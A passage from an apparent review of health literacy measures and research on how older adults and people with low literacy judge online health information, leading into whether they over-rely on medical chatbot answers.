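Researchers also have to decide what to do with people whose eyesight is too poor to read the test. Many studies leave them out. Morris and colleagues, who tested 999 adults with diabetes in and around Vermont, instead classed everyone who couldn't take the S-TOFHLA because of poor vision or another impairment as having limited reading ability. These people made up 26 of the 170 in that category. This classification makes sense for a doctor who wants to know which patients need help with a leaflet. But it would group a retired nurse who has lost her sight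 with a man who never learned to read well, although she could judge a chatbot's spoken answer far better than he could.

The postal survey of ice cream labels has a similar weakness. Weiss writes that an interviewer should always read the questions aloud, because reading them oneself adds a second task. In two studies where people took the test on their own, only about half completed it. The postal survey counted blank answers as wrong, so some people over 75 may have scored low because the form put them off. Persoskie and colleagues note that other people may have had help from a relative, which would raise their scores, and that people with very low literacy probably never returned the survey.

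### Asking people instead of testing them

Tests take time and can embarrass people, so many researchers ask about reading difficulties instead. The Single Item Literacy Screener is one question about how often a person needs someone to help them read instructions, pamphlets or other written material from a doctor or pharmacy. Answers range from "never" to "always", and "sometimes" or more often counts as a sign of difficulty. The Brief Health Literacy Screen has three questions and is scored from 0 to 12. *Evaluation of Health Literacy Levels and Associated Factors Among Patients*, a study of heart patients in Qatar, classified scores of 0 to 6 as inadequate health literacy and 7 to 9 as marginal.

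Morris and colleagues compared the single question with S-TOFHLA. The question identified 54% of the people with limited reading ability and correctly ruled out limited ability in 83% of the others. Of the 229 people who said they needed help at least sometimes, only 92 had limited reading ability. Another 78 people had limited ability but said they rarely or never needed help. The researchers suggest that some of them didn't realise they had a problem, were ashamed of it or misunderstood the question. They also note that needing help is not the same as reading badly. A good reader may want help with a complicated consent form, while a poor reader may be used to managing without help.

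These errors affect any study that sorts people with one question, as some chatbot studies do. In the Vermont sample, 40% of the people the question flagged had limited reading ability, compared with 10% of those it cleared. If people with limited ability followed 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and everyone else followed 40%, the flagged group would follow 48% (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40) and the cleared group 42%. The real difference of 20 points would shrink to six, which a small study could easily miss.

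The European Health Literacy Survey questionnaire, or HLS-EU-Q47, covers much more. It grew out of the four-part model of health literacy and is the basis for the German figures given earlier. People rate how difficult 47 tasks are, from "very difficult" to "very easy". The tasks include judging whether information about illness in the media is reliable and when a second opinion might be necessary.

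In the original scoring, each answer is worth between 1 point (very difficult) and 4 points (very easy), and the score is

(average answer − 1) × 50 ÷ 3

which gives a number from 0 to 50. Somebody who finds all 47 tasks "fairly easy" has an average of 3 and a score of 33.3, just inside the "sufficient" band. If that person changes a single answer to "fairly difficult", the score drops to 32.98, which is "problematic" and counts as low health literacy. This helps explain how surveys can find that more than half of a country has low health literacy. Many of those people are not struggling with most tasks.

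The appraisal questions are the hardest to interpret. A woman who believed a false story about vaccines, and has since learned it was false, may say that judging media reports is difficult. Her neighbour, who still believes the story, may say it is easy and get a better score for that answer.

The Health Literacy Questionnaire, from Australia, has nine scales and no total score, so it can show that a person is strong in one area and weak in another. Its appraisal scale has statements about habits such as comparing sources and checking whether new health information is true. This comes close to measuring verification, although someone can check often and still choose bad sources. Another scale covers whether a person has people who can help with health matters. Reading tests such as TOFHLA leave this out, but a well-informed relative may help someone who cannot check a chatbot's answer alone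 more than scoring several points higher on the test would.

### Questionnaires about online skills

The best-known questionnaire on eHealth literacy is eHEALS, the eHealth Literacy Scale, which Norman and Skinner published in 2006. People rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most are about finding and using information, and two are directly about evaluating it, including "I can tell high quality from low quality health resources on the Internet".

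The Digital Health Literacy Instrument has more detailed questions. People rate how easy or difficult they find it to decide whether online information is reliable, whether somebody wrote it to sell a product, whether other websites agree and whether it applies to them. The original version also has seven test questions, one for each skill it covers, but most of the score comes from self-ratings.

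Wang and Luan (2022), in *Research progress on digital health literacy of older adults*, reviewed 47 studies and found no instrument made only for older people. One questionnaire they describe, the 19-item e-HLS, has some items about checking who owns or sponsors a website and others about believing that online health information is credible, balanced and accurate. If researchers add up all the answers, people earn points for both checking and believing. Someone who trusts this information but rarely checks its source could still do well on the belief items, so using the total to predict overreliance could be misleading.

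### The gap between self-ratings and skill

To find out whether people who rate their skills highly are more skilled, researchers have to test the same people. In *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?*, van der Vaart, van Deursen and colleagues (2011) had 88 people in the eastern Netherlands rate themselves on eHEALS, then gave them nine computer assignments, such as finding a clinic's web address or making a decision based on several sources. The correlation between eHEALS scores and the number of assignments completed was .18, low enough to be due to chance. For the assignments on finding information, it was .05.

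The researchers had decided beforehand that they wanted a correlation of at least .4, and they concluded that the validity of eHEALS needed further study. With 88 people, a result of .18 is compatible with a true correlation between about zero and just under .4. A close relationship between eHEALS scores and skill is therefore unlikely, though a weak one remains possible. The participants were adults in general, with an average age of 43.

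*Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy* (Neter and Brainin, 2017) tested 82 Israelis aged 50 and over (average age 67). Researchers visited them at home in 2014 and 2015 with a laptop and 15 tasks, and helped anyone who got stuck. Success rates were 83% for finding information, 73% for understanding it, 63% for appraising it and 57% for applying it.

Self-ratings and performance had a correlation of .34, so the ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people would be in the same half of the group on both measures, compared with 50% by chance. The statements about appraisal had weaker correlations, between .21 and .25, with the various skills that participants demonstrated.

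Participants' self-ratings partly reflected their performance. The weaker half rated themselves 2.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 in the stronger half, and the researchers also judged them less confident. Many of them apparently had some idea that they were struggling. They were also older, with an average age of 72 compared with 62, and had used the internet for fewer years.

These 82 people were not typical of their age group. Almost three quarters had studied beyond secondary school, and two thirds joined the study through personal contacts. Neter and Brainin did not test their health literacy separately, so the results concern older adults and not people with low health literacy. The 63% for appraisal also does not apply directly to chatbots. Success on the appraisal tasks correlated with general computer skills (.69), so some participants may have failed because they had trouble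 with the browser or an unfamiliar laptop. A chatbot removes much of that difficulty, but the user has to judge a single finished answer instead of several websites.

Results from younger people suggest that eHEALS may measure more than self-confidence. Del Giudice, Bravo and colleagues (2018), in *Correlation Between eHealth Literacy and Health Literacy Using the eHealth Literacy Scale*, surveyed 868 people in north-eastern Italy, most of them in their twenties or thirties. Those who had studied or worked in health care scored 31.9 out of 40, much higher than the 26.7 scored by the others. The gap was widest on the statement about having the skills to evaluate online health resources. The health care group may have scored higher because they had better skills, or because their training made them more confident. The survey had no tasks to test those skills, so it can't separate the two explanations.

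Self-ratings are often only weakly related to ability, in health and in many other areas. *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* (Crocker, Feng and Duncan, 2023) cites an older analysis of 55 studies of many kinds of ability, which found an average correlation of .29 between the two. The paper discusses two explanations. First, people tend to confuse doing something smoothly with doing it well, so someone who always finds an answer online may assume it is a good one. Second, the knowledge needed to notice a mistake is often the same knowledge that would have prevented it. Both explanations probably apply even more to chatbots, since anyone who can type or speak a question gets a smooth answer.

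A weak correlation shows that self-ratings rank people in the wrong order, but it does not by itself show that people overrate themselves. Some capable people rate themselves too low, which matters particularly for older adults. An experienced patient who thinks she is bad at "computer things" may reject good advice, while her low eHEALS score would suggest that she is at risk of accepting bad advice.

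Despite these problems, most studies measure eHealth literacy only through self-ratings. Crocker and colleagues found that 280 of 313 studies (89.5%) did so. The other 33 used 29 different performance measures, so their results are hard to compare. Some measures had people search the internet for answers to health questions, and others had them judge the quality of websites, which is the closest to a direct test of appraisal. The review covers research up to June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and none of these measures was designed for a chatbot's answers.

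### AI literacy and AI health literacy

Researchers have since begun to describe the skills people need to use health information from AI. Scherenberg defines AI health literacy as the ability to understand such information, assess its evidence and limits, judge whether AI is suitable for the task, recognise risk, and seek professional help when necessary. She divides this into three questions: what the person is using AI for, in what circumstances they receive the answer, and whether they can check it.

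The woman with back pain who takes warfarin illustrates all three. She is asking which medicine to take, so a wrong answer could harm her directly. She is in pain and perhaps listening to the answer instead of reading it, which makes it easier to miss a warning. She could ring a pharmacist to check the answer, but only if it occurs to her that it needs checking. None of this requires her to know how a language model works. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a framework from 2026, goes further by including trust calibration in its definition of AI health literacy. Under that definition, user C has more AI health literacy than user A.

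It is much easier to include calibration in a definition than to measure it. Scherenberg says her framework is not a validated test. Most existing scales cover AI in general and take the same approach as eHEALS. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale has 12 statements, three each on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals range from 12 to 84 (*Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*). This scale was the most common instrument in *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, a review of studies that mostly relied on self-reports. Two of those studies used MAILS, a longer scale with 34 items, and supplemented it with open questions or academic assessments.

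Newer scales are more specialised, but they are not designed for patients. *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers* (Ang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale for Nurses* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) present scales for professionals, who can draw on training that most chatbot users lack.

A high score on either of two scales used with teenagers doesn't show that a person can catch an error. *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles differ in academic self-efficacy and subjective well-being* describes a version of the ChatGPT Literacy Scale with an "information evaluation" section, in which people rate their own ability to judge whether AI-generated information is credible and accurate, without seeing any. The scale in *The impact of generative AI health knowledge acquisition on adolescents’ physical activity* is about learning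 health facts from AI, and covers how understandable and logical the answers seem and how willing and confident people are to act on them. Fluent false answers also seem understandable and logical, and somebody who acts on every answer would get a high score.

To test whether people can detect wrong chatbot answers, researchers would have to show them some. *Making decisions about health information on social media* suggests a way to do this. The researchers gave participants four questions from the Newest Vital Sign, but they had to write their own material to study how people judge health claims. They took 60 true statements from sources such as the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and changed a word or phrase in each to make a false version.

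Researchers could do the same with chatbot answers, half of them correct and half with a planted error. The score would measure how well each person tells accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so anyone who accepted or rejected everything would get zero. Large print, no time limit and a spoken version would keep eyesight and reading speed from distorting the results. To test verification too, researchers could let people look things up or phone somebody before they decide.

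Choosing the errors would be the hard part. A swapped word is easy to plant, but current chatbots rarely make that kind of mistake. They are more likely to leave out a question about other medicines, or to tell a patient with worsening asthma to see a doctor tomorrow. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, and even physicians disagreed about the right answer in the asthma case.

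## How older and low-literacy adults judge online health information

Few health literacy tests measure whether people can spot a false claim, so most evidence on how people judge health information comes from studies of websites. Researchers have watched people search, asked them to rate pages and, more recently, recorded their browsing.

### The cues people go by

In *Consumers’ Evaluation of Web-Based Health Information Quality*, Zhang and Kim (2022) combined 147 studies of the factors associated with a good opinion of online health information. The table gives some of the average correlations.

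| Feature of the website | Correlation with how highly people rated the information |
|---|---|
| Easy to navigate | .56 |
| Attractive design | .49 |
| Easy to understand | .49 |
| Trustworthy source | .28 |
| Comprehensive content | .21 (could be due to chance) |
| Expert source | .20 (could be due to chance) |
| Endorsed by other users | .10 |

These figures measure people's opinions of the information, and those opinions may be wrong. A company selling a useless supplement can pay for clear menus, attractive pictures and short sentences.

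Zhang and Kim conclude that people rely mostly on surface cues such as design, but this finding may partly reflect survey methods. Someone who likes a website tends to praise its layout, wording and information on the same questionnaire, which raises all the correlations. Experiments are less prone to this because researchers usually change one feature and see whether the ratings change. In experiments alone, the average correlation was .26 for design, .22 for source and .21 for content. Design was only slightly ahead, and its figure comes from just six samples. People apparently consider the source somewhat, but no single cue has much influence.

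The same cue can also make one site more credible and another less so. In *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility*, Walther, Wang and Loh (2004) showed 156 adults a mock home page about arthritis or depression. The text was the same for everyone, but the web address and the presence of advertisements varied. Advertisements tended to make .org pages less credible and .com or .edu pages more credible. Perhaps people expect charities not to sell things and think a commercial site looks unfinished without advertisements.

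People also judge health information by whether it agrees with what they already believe. *Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information* (Diviani, van den Putte et al., 2015) describes a German study in which Feufel and Stahl observed 22 adults searching for health information. The less skilled searchers, who were 50 or over, trusted a website because it confirmed what they already thought in 21 of 30 cases (70%). The skilled searchers, who were under 30, did so in 4 of 28 cases (14%) and usually trusted a site because it contained what they were looking for. The younger group was also better educated and more used to the web, so the difference may not be due to age.

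Checking new information against old knowledge is often sensible, as when an experienced patient notices a strange recommendation. But when the old belief is wrong, this check makes false pages seem right and correct ones seem mistaken.

### The checks people describe and the checks they make

People often know how they should judge a health website but don't do it when they search. In a 2002 study, Eysenbach and Köhler asked people how they judged such sites and also watched them search. According to Walther and colleagues, participants said they would look for a scientific or official source, the owner's credentials and signs that the page was up to date, but they almost entirely ignored these things when they searched. They chose from the top of the search results, spent a median of 37 seconds on a site and could remember which site their information came from only 23% of the time.

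The results of a US survey from around the same time look more reassuring, with 58% of people who looked up health information saying they checked who was providing it. But some may have been describing what they considered good practice, or remembering the few times they did check.

Skipping these checks is sometimes reasonable. Someone who wants to know how long a cold lasts has little reason to research a website's owner, and the first few search results may well be reliable. But a person who chooses the top result leaves most of the appraisal to the search engine, and may not notice when it ranks a bad page first.

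The gap between how people describe their behaviour and how they behave also affects newer research on older adults. *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, a 2026 survey of 101 older people who watch short health videos, describes how viewers combine the usefulness of the content, the speaker's credentials and the style of presentation to judge a video's credibility. Their answers show that they know credentials matter, but researchers would have to watch them choose videos to find out how often they look for credentials.

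### Older adults looking up an illness

In *Older Adult Experience of Online Diagnosis*, Luger, Houston and Suls (2014) watched 79 people in Iowa aged 50 or over (average age 64) search for a diagnosis. Each participant read a description of either glandular fever or scarlet fever without being told which illness it was. Saying their thoughts aloud, they then had up to half an hour to identify it using Google or the symptom checker on WebMD, a commercial health website.

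Only 22 of the 79 participants (28%) in Luger and colleagues' study mentioned where the information came from or whether they could trust it. Almost all of them talked about navigating the websites, and 64 (81%) had trouble with them. Luger and colleagues suggest that navigation may have left participants with less attention for judging sources.

Thirty-two participants (41%) named the right illness. Of these, 28% had mentioned the source, the same share as among those who got it wrong, so ignoring the source was probably not the main reason for the errors. The difficult part was matching symptoms to an illness, which people can get wrong even when every page they read is accurate. The most common approach was to rule out an illness if its page listed symptoms that the description lacked. This is risky because patients rarely have every symptom on a list, but participants who got the answer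 right did it just as often as those who got it wrong.

Those who chose the wrong illness were slightly older (66 on average, compared with 62) and used their home computers less (16 hours a week, compared with 23). They also more often said they lacked confidence in their answer (45%, compared with 28%), so some of them sensed they might be wrong. The differences in age and computer use are larger than chance would usually produce, but with groups this small, the difference in confidence could easily be due to chance.

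A think-aloud study can miss judgements that people make silently. A participant who clicked on the Mayo Clinic's page because she recognised the hospital's name may not have thought this worth mentioning. Luger and colleagues also had no younger comparison group, and they note that earlier studies of young and middle-aged adults found the same lack of attention to sources. The study is therefore weak evidence that older people pay less attention to sources than younger people do. The study also doesn't cover people with low literacy. Every participant had been to college and just over half had a postgraduate degree, which makes it more striking that so few of them talked about sources.

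### Why some older people distrust the web

Older people have often been warier of online health information than younger people. In *Trust in the Internet as a Health Resource Among Older Adults*, Zulman, Kirch and colleagues (2011) analysed a telephone survey of 1,450 Americans aged 50 and over. Internet users aged 65 or over had 37% lower odds of trusting online health information than those aged 50 to 64, after adjusting for education, health and similar differences.

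The researchers then looked for possible explanations for the gap. When they allowed for years of internet experience and technical problems, the figure rose only to 0.69. When they next allowed for whether people found online health information frustrating or confusing, and how often they checked who had provided it, the figure rose to 0.96, leaving almost no age difference. Older people who found the information manageable and noticed its source apparently trusted it about as much as people in their fifties did.

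Zulman and colleagues conclude that clearer websites with obvious sources might build trust among older people. But distrust could also come first, leading people to give up quickly, call the internet confusing and see no point in checking who wrote a page. The interviews date from 2004, so the youngest people in the 65-and-over group would now be about 87. People reaching 65 today have had much longer to get used to the web.

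Some older adults still find online health information confusing. In *Determinants of digital health literacy among older adult patients with chronic diseases*, a 2025 interview study, patients complained about small text, too many advertisements and articles that turned out to be selling medicine. One dismissed online claims to cure cancer as nonsense. Another didn't know which sources to trust when they gave opposite answers to the same question. Doubting everything helps people reject an absurd cancer cure, but to choose between two plausible pages about blood pressure tablets, they have to trust some sources more than others.

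A Saudi survey suggests that people with higher eHealth literacy differentiate more between sources of health information. In *eHealth Literacy and Trust in Health Information Sources*, Alhewiti (2025) surveyed 407 adults who did not work or study in health care. Those with higher scores on eHEALS, a questionnaire about online health skills, trusted specialist health websites more and social media less. The survey found no such link for general websites and search engines. This pattern resembles what Lee and See call resolution, in which trust differs between good and bad systems. However, eHEALS scores are self-ratings, and knowing that specialist websites have a better reputation than social media is easier than judging a particular page.

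Average eHEALS scores fell with age. The average was 27 out of 40 for the whole sample, but 20 for people over 65. These older respondents may not represent older Saudis in general, because Alhewiti recruited people online through 15 well-connected local residents, who passed the survey link on to their contacts.

### What older people visit

Browsing records do not depend on people accurately reporting their own behavior. In *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) combined survey answers from 1,059 US adults with records of the websites and YouTube videos they opened over about four weeks in late 2023. The participants had agreed to let a polling company track their devices.

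The research team identified more than 1,000 websites with health content and classed 78 as having low credibility. According to *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, a summary from the researchers' own university, the University of Utah, only 13% of participants visited any of the 78, and these visits made up 3% of all visits to health websites. Most participants of any age therefore saw little or none of this material on websites.

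Older participants, particularly those over 60, visited low-credibility health websites more often. This was partly because older people look up health information more often, but these sites also made up a larger share of their health browsing. On YouTube, older people watched fewer videos overall, but a higher proportion came from low-credibility sources.

The University of Utah also reports that the top 10% of participants accounted for more than three quarters of visits to low-credibility health sites. That share could arise without heavy use by anyone, because 87% of participants made no such visits. If the other 13% had each made the same number of visits, the top 10% would still account for about 77% of the total, but the top 1% would account for only about 8%. The top 1% actually accounted for 37%, according to a summary of *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*.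 A few people therefore did use these sites heavily, including one who made 122 visits in the four weeks, compared with an average of 0.5.

People who believed false health claims were more likely to visit these sites, but they could have picked up the beliefs there or gone there because they already held them. Lyons told the university that people mostly typed in the address or came from another low-credibility site, rather than arriving through Google or Facebook. This suggests that many visits were deliberate. Better search rankings would do little for people who arrive this way.

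The records show which pages people opened, but not what they thought of them. An older man may open an article about a miracle cure for arthritis and not believe it. The team also classified whole websites instead of individual pages, so they counted a visit to an accurate article on an unreliable site as exposure, but not a visit to a misleading article on a reputable site.

### Good at spotting falsehoods, but more likely to share them

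Lyons studied political news using survey experiments with about 10,000 people and browsing records from about 4,500. Adults over 60 were, on average, about as sceptical of false headlines as younger people, but they were more likely to read and share misinformation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026). It is unclear why older people open and share more false stories if they can recognise them.

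Poor technology skills are one possible explanation. Older people in Lyons's samples knew less about how the online world works, but they knew more about how journalists produce news. Lyons also questions whether mental decline is to blame. Older people did better on tests of cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and reject an answer that feels right but is wrong. However, this ability made less difference to how well they judged news than it did among younger people. Lyons says older people tend to rely more on what they already know, which saves mental effort.

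In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) thinks political loyalty is more important. Older Americans are more strongly attached to a party and show more congeniality bias, a tendency to seek out and believe information that fits their views. He adds that most dubious material online leans to the right, whereas survey experiments use a balanced set of headlines. An invented example shows how older people could do as well as younger people in experiments but worse online. Suppose an older conservative rejects 90% of false stories that favour the left and 50% of those that favour the right, while a younger person rejects 70% of both. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, both people reject 70%. But if 80% of the false stories online favour the right, the older person rejects only 58% of them overall (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90), while the younger person still rejects 70%.

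Older people's social networks may also contribute to this. Lyons argues that these networks are smaller and more like-minded, which gives older people more reason to share a story their friends will enjoy.

Part of the mismatch also comes from comparing two different measurements. Survey experiments use stories that are definitely false, while browsing studies count visits to unreliable websites, which also publish many stories that are not completely made up. Somebody could read ten accurate articles on such a site, reject its one false article and still be counted as a frequent consumer of misinformation. Lyons told PsyPost that allowing for such differences helps explain the mismatch.

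It is less clear that the puzzle exists for health information. According to the University of Utah, Lyons found a much larger effect of age for politics than for health, and he points out that sharing a false health story doesn't make people feel they are supporting their side. Party loyalty can't directly explain why someone believes that a supplement cures arthritis, but political habits still matter somewhat, since people who read low-credibility political news were also more likely to come across low-credibility health content.

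Skill at judging claims also seems to matter more in health. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025) had 593 US adults rate the accuracy of 18 cancer headlines, 12 true and 6 false. Each person's score was their average rating for the true headlines minus their average for the false ones. This score is similar to sensitivity to accuracy, but it uses ratings instead of actions.

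People with lower scores were more likely to visit low-credibility health websites during the four weeks of tracking. People who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the top sixth, were about 7 percentage points less likely to visit one. The link was significantly stronger than in a similar study of political news. People's ratings of their own ability had no clear link to their visits. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, so many of the people most likely to visit these sites did not know they were worse than others at recognising false claims.

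Older people may also be worse than younger people at judging claims about cancer. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole*, a short account of the browsing study, reports that older participants had the most trouble rating the accuracy of headlines and claims about the causes of cancer. This conflicts with Lyons's general argument that older people's engagement with dubious content, including health content, isn't due to an inability to detect falsehoods. The difference in subject may explain the conflict. Knowing how newspapers work and remembering decades of politics can help people spot a false story about a senator, but are little help in judging whether a food additive causes tumours. If so, results from political headlines overstate how well prepared older people are for false health claims.

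### What research on low health literacy has found

Diviani and colleagues reviewed 38 non-experimental studies, published between 2001 and 2013, on how people with low health literacy or related difficulties evaluate online health information. They concluded that people with low literacy tend to be worse at evaluating this information and to trust it less. Both conclusions depend heavily on studies of education, since 33 of the 38 looked at schooling and only four measured health literacy.

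The strongest of the four is a 2004 study in which Benotsch and colleagues showed two web pages to 324 people with HIV in Atlanta. One was from JAMA, a respected medical journal, and the other promoted an unfounded cure for AIDS. People with lower scores on TOFHLA, the test where people fill gaps in medical texts, rated the false cure higher and the journal page lower than people with higher scores did. They were therefore worse at telling a good page from a bad one, like user A in the earlier example, and not simply more trusting.

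Participants rated each page's usefulness and relevance as well as its accuracy, so the medical journal article may have received low ratings because some of them couldn't follow it. That wouldn't explain the high ratings for the false cure. People with less schooling also rated the false cure as more credible, but they rated the journal page about the same as everyone else did. A 2006 study of 419 people with HIV found the same thing.

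The other three studies that measured health literacy are less informative about whether people can tell good pages from bad ones:

- Ghaddar and colleagues tested 261 high school students in Texas with the Newest Vital Sign, the ice cream label test. Those with low scores also rated their own eHealth skills lower, but they did not have to judge any websites.
- Zoellner and colleagues used the same test with 177 adults in the Mississippi Delta and found no link between health literacy and trust in online information about food and diet.
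- Mackert and colleagues held focus groups with 43 parents who had low health literacy. They judged websites by their position in the search results, the quality of the pictures, celebrity endorsements and who had written them. Almost all distrusted the government as a source, but they generally trusted university researchers.

The parents' distrust of government illustrates that checking the source doesn't guarantee a good judgement. Official health websites are usually accurate, so a person who looks for a government logo and leaves on finding one will often reject sound advice. Mackert's study had no comparison group with higher health literacy, so it can't show whether other parents judge websites differently.

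The evidence that people with low literacy trust online health information less is weaker than the review's summary suggests. Only Zoellner's study compared trust with measured health literacy, and it found no link. Of 17 studies of education, ten found that less educated people trusted online health information less, two found that they trusted it more, four found no difference and one had mixed results. One of the four that found no difference did find less trust among people who had trouble understanding health information. Another study found less trust among people who were uncomfortable speaking English. These findings suggest that people with less education often trust online health information less, but they do not show that low health literacy itself reduces trust.

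People can have less trust in online health information in general and still trust particular pages too much. Survey questions about trust in online health information cover millions of pages, most of which respondents will never see. In Feufel and Stahl's study, both skilled and less skilled searchers doubted the quality of online information, but their doubts disappeared once they had opened a website. General distrust might keep people from looking things up, but it gives them little protection when they do.

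Zhang and Kim's later analysis did not settle the question. Across six samples, people with higher health literacy rated online health information somewhat higher (a correlation of .22), but this could have been due to chance. The results varied so much that the true correlation could be clearly negative in some settings and strongly positive in others. One would expect this variation if skilled readers rate good pages higher and bad pages lower than other people do, in which case averaging across both kinds of page would hide their skill.

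### Eight adult learners search for answers

*Internet Usage by Low-Literacy Adults Seeking Health Information* (Birru, Monaco and colleagues, 2004) gives the clearest picture of how low literacy affects online searches, though it covered only eight people, all from a reading programme in Pittsburgh. They were 41.5 years old on average and read at the level expected of children between about 8 and 14. All had taken a short computer workshop, since several had little or no experience of the internet.

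The participants used Google to look up the three main treatments for lung cancer and what the diabetes drug metformin does. Only one found all three treatments, and two found the answer about metformin. Those two read it aloud from the page but couldn't put it into their own words, so they may have recognised the right sentence without fully understanding it.

Then the researchers took them to a page on the American Cancer Society's website and asked them to find two ways to help prevent bowel cancer. Five of the eight succeeded, compared with 3 successful answers out of 16 when they had found pages themselves. The text they needed was at about the reading level of a 13-year-old, while the pages they had found themselves were at about the level of a 16- or 17-year-old. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from starting on a suitable website and how much from the simpler text,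 and the last question may also have been easier.

Seven of the eight participants opened paid links, which Google displayed in coloured boxes beside and above the ordinary results, and five used information from them in their answers. Half of those looking for lung cancer treatments ended up on the same website, which sold a dietary supplement and claimed that it cured cancer. The paid pages were no easier to read than the others, but Birru and colleagues think the links' short titles and coloured boxes made them more attractive. Paid links also appeared when someone misspelled a search term, so typing "lung caner" brought up advertisements about lung cancer but mostly irrelevant ordinary results.

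Some participants filled gaps in their understanding with what they already knew. One said the lung cancer page he was reading was about giving up smoking, although none of the pages he had opened mentioned smoking. His guess was reasonable, but it shows that a person can come away from a page believing something that isn't on it.

Afterwards, seven of the eight said it was very easy to find trustworthy information on the internet. They may have said this to be polite to researchers who worked with a local hospital, or because they were embarrassed about their reading. They may also have had no way to tell that the supplement website was a bad source.

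The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these problems are, or whether better readers who were also new to the internet would have avoided them. Its search results also date from 2003. But it makes the ratings in the Atlanta study easier to understand, because a reader who can follow only part of a page has to decide whether to trust it from its title, its pictures and the few sentences that make sense.

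### How the two groups' difficulties differ

The 78-year-old retired nurse from earlier can understand most health pages and notice a dangerous dose. Research on older adults suggests that she is most at risk on subjects where she already has a firm opinion. If she believes that a vitamin prevents dementia, she may go straight to a website that supports her belief, read it easily and find it convincing. She may also get lost among menus and advertisements, which leaves her less attention for judging what she reads. Even a careful reading test would not detect either problem.

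The 35-year-old man who struggles with reading has trouble earlier. He may misspell a search term, choose an advertisement because it is the clearest thing on the screen, and understand only part of the page it leads to. He has no particular loyalty to the supplement company, but he can't tell from the page that its claims are false. Simpler text on a reliable site would help him more than the nurse, and would do little to change her mind about the vitamin, since she already understands the pages that contradict her.

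An 80-year-old woman who left school at 12 may have both kinds of difficulty, but the studies provide little evidence about people like her. Luger and colleagues recruited educated people over 50, while Birru and colleagues recruited poor readers who were mostly middle-aged. Their results can't be compared directly, because participants in one study tried to name an illness from a list of symptoms, while those in the other tried to find out what a drug does. The browsing data may also leave her out, since people who rarely go online are unlikely to join a panel that tracks their devices. If her daughter looks up health information for her, her exposure to bad websites depends mainly on how well the daughter judges them.

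## Do weak evaluation skills lead to overreliance on chatbots?

Someone who has trouble judging a website will probably have trouble judging a chatbot's answer too. It seems to follow that older adults and people with low health literacy will act on more bad advice. The argument has four premises:

1. These users detect fewer errors than other people do.
2. Chatbots remove the clues that helped people judge websites, and write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.
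3. Checking an answer costs these users more effort, so they do it less.
4. People who cannot judge an answer tend to accept it.

The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that chatbots give everyone equally good answers. People who get worse answers could follow more wrong advice even if they judge answers as well as anyone else.

### Who notices an error

Research on websites gives clearer evidence of trouble spotting errors among people with low health literacy than among older adults. Diviani and colleagues concluded that people with low literacy tend to be worse at evaluating online health information, but Lyons found that older Americans were about as sceptical of false political headlines as younger people.

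Chatbot answers may be so hard to judge that almost everyone does it badly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians considered ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm, but the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally. The laypeople were about 25 on average, and all were at university or had a degree. If even they catch almost no errors, older people and people with low health literacy can't do much worse. But ten people is a tiny sample, and the answers contained few made-up claims to catch.

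Older people also have experience of their own illnesses. Suppose a woman who has taken warfarin for 12 years asks what she can eat, and the chatbot tells her to give up green vegetables. She may know from her clinic that she can eat them if she eats about the same amount each week. A 30-year-old who started warfarin last week might miss the mistake, even with a higher score on every health literacy test.

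Experience helps less with a new drug or an unfamiliar symptom, and it can mislead. A man who has had heartburn for years may readily accept an answer that mistakes the pain of a heart attack for heartburn. How much experience helps is unknown, because the main experiments ask people to judge strangers' questions or invented cases. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well older people catch errors about illnesses they have lived with for years.

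### Fluent answers and trust

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people notice when an AI's medical answer is poor. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but GPT-3 dates from 2020.

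In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
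| Easy to understand (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants barely distinguished accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, accepting the accurate ones only 8 percentage points more often. This result measures their opinions, not their actions. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

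Participants who accepted a low-accuracy answer were not always clearly wrong, however, because an answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew they were rating an AI, which may have made them harsher. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally. People might be better at judging plainly dangerous errors than the 8-point gap suggests.

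The doctors' answers were also at a disadvantage because some read like hurried forum posts. One about taping fingers to prevent injury misspells "circulation" and leaves a letter out of "get", while GPT-3's version is tidy. Typing errors like these can alert readers to a carelessly written website, but chatbots rarely make them, even when their answers are wrong.

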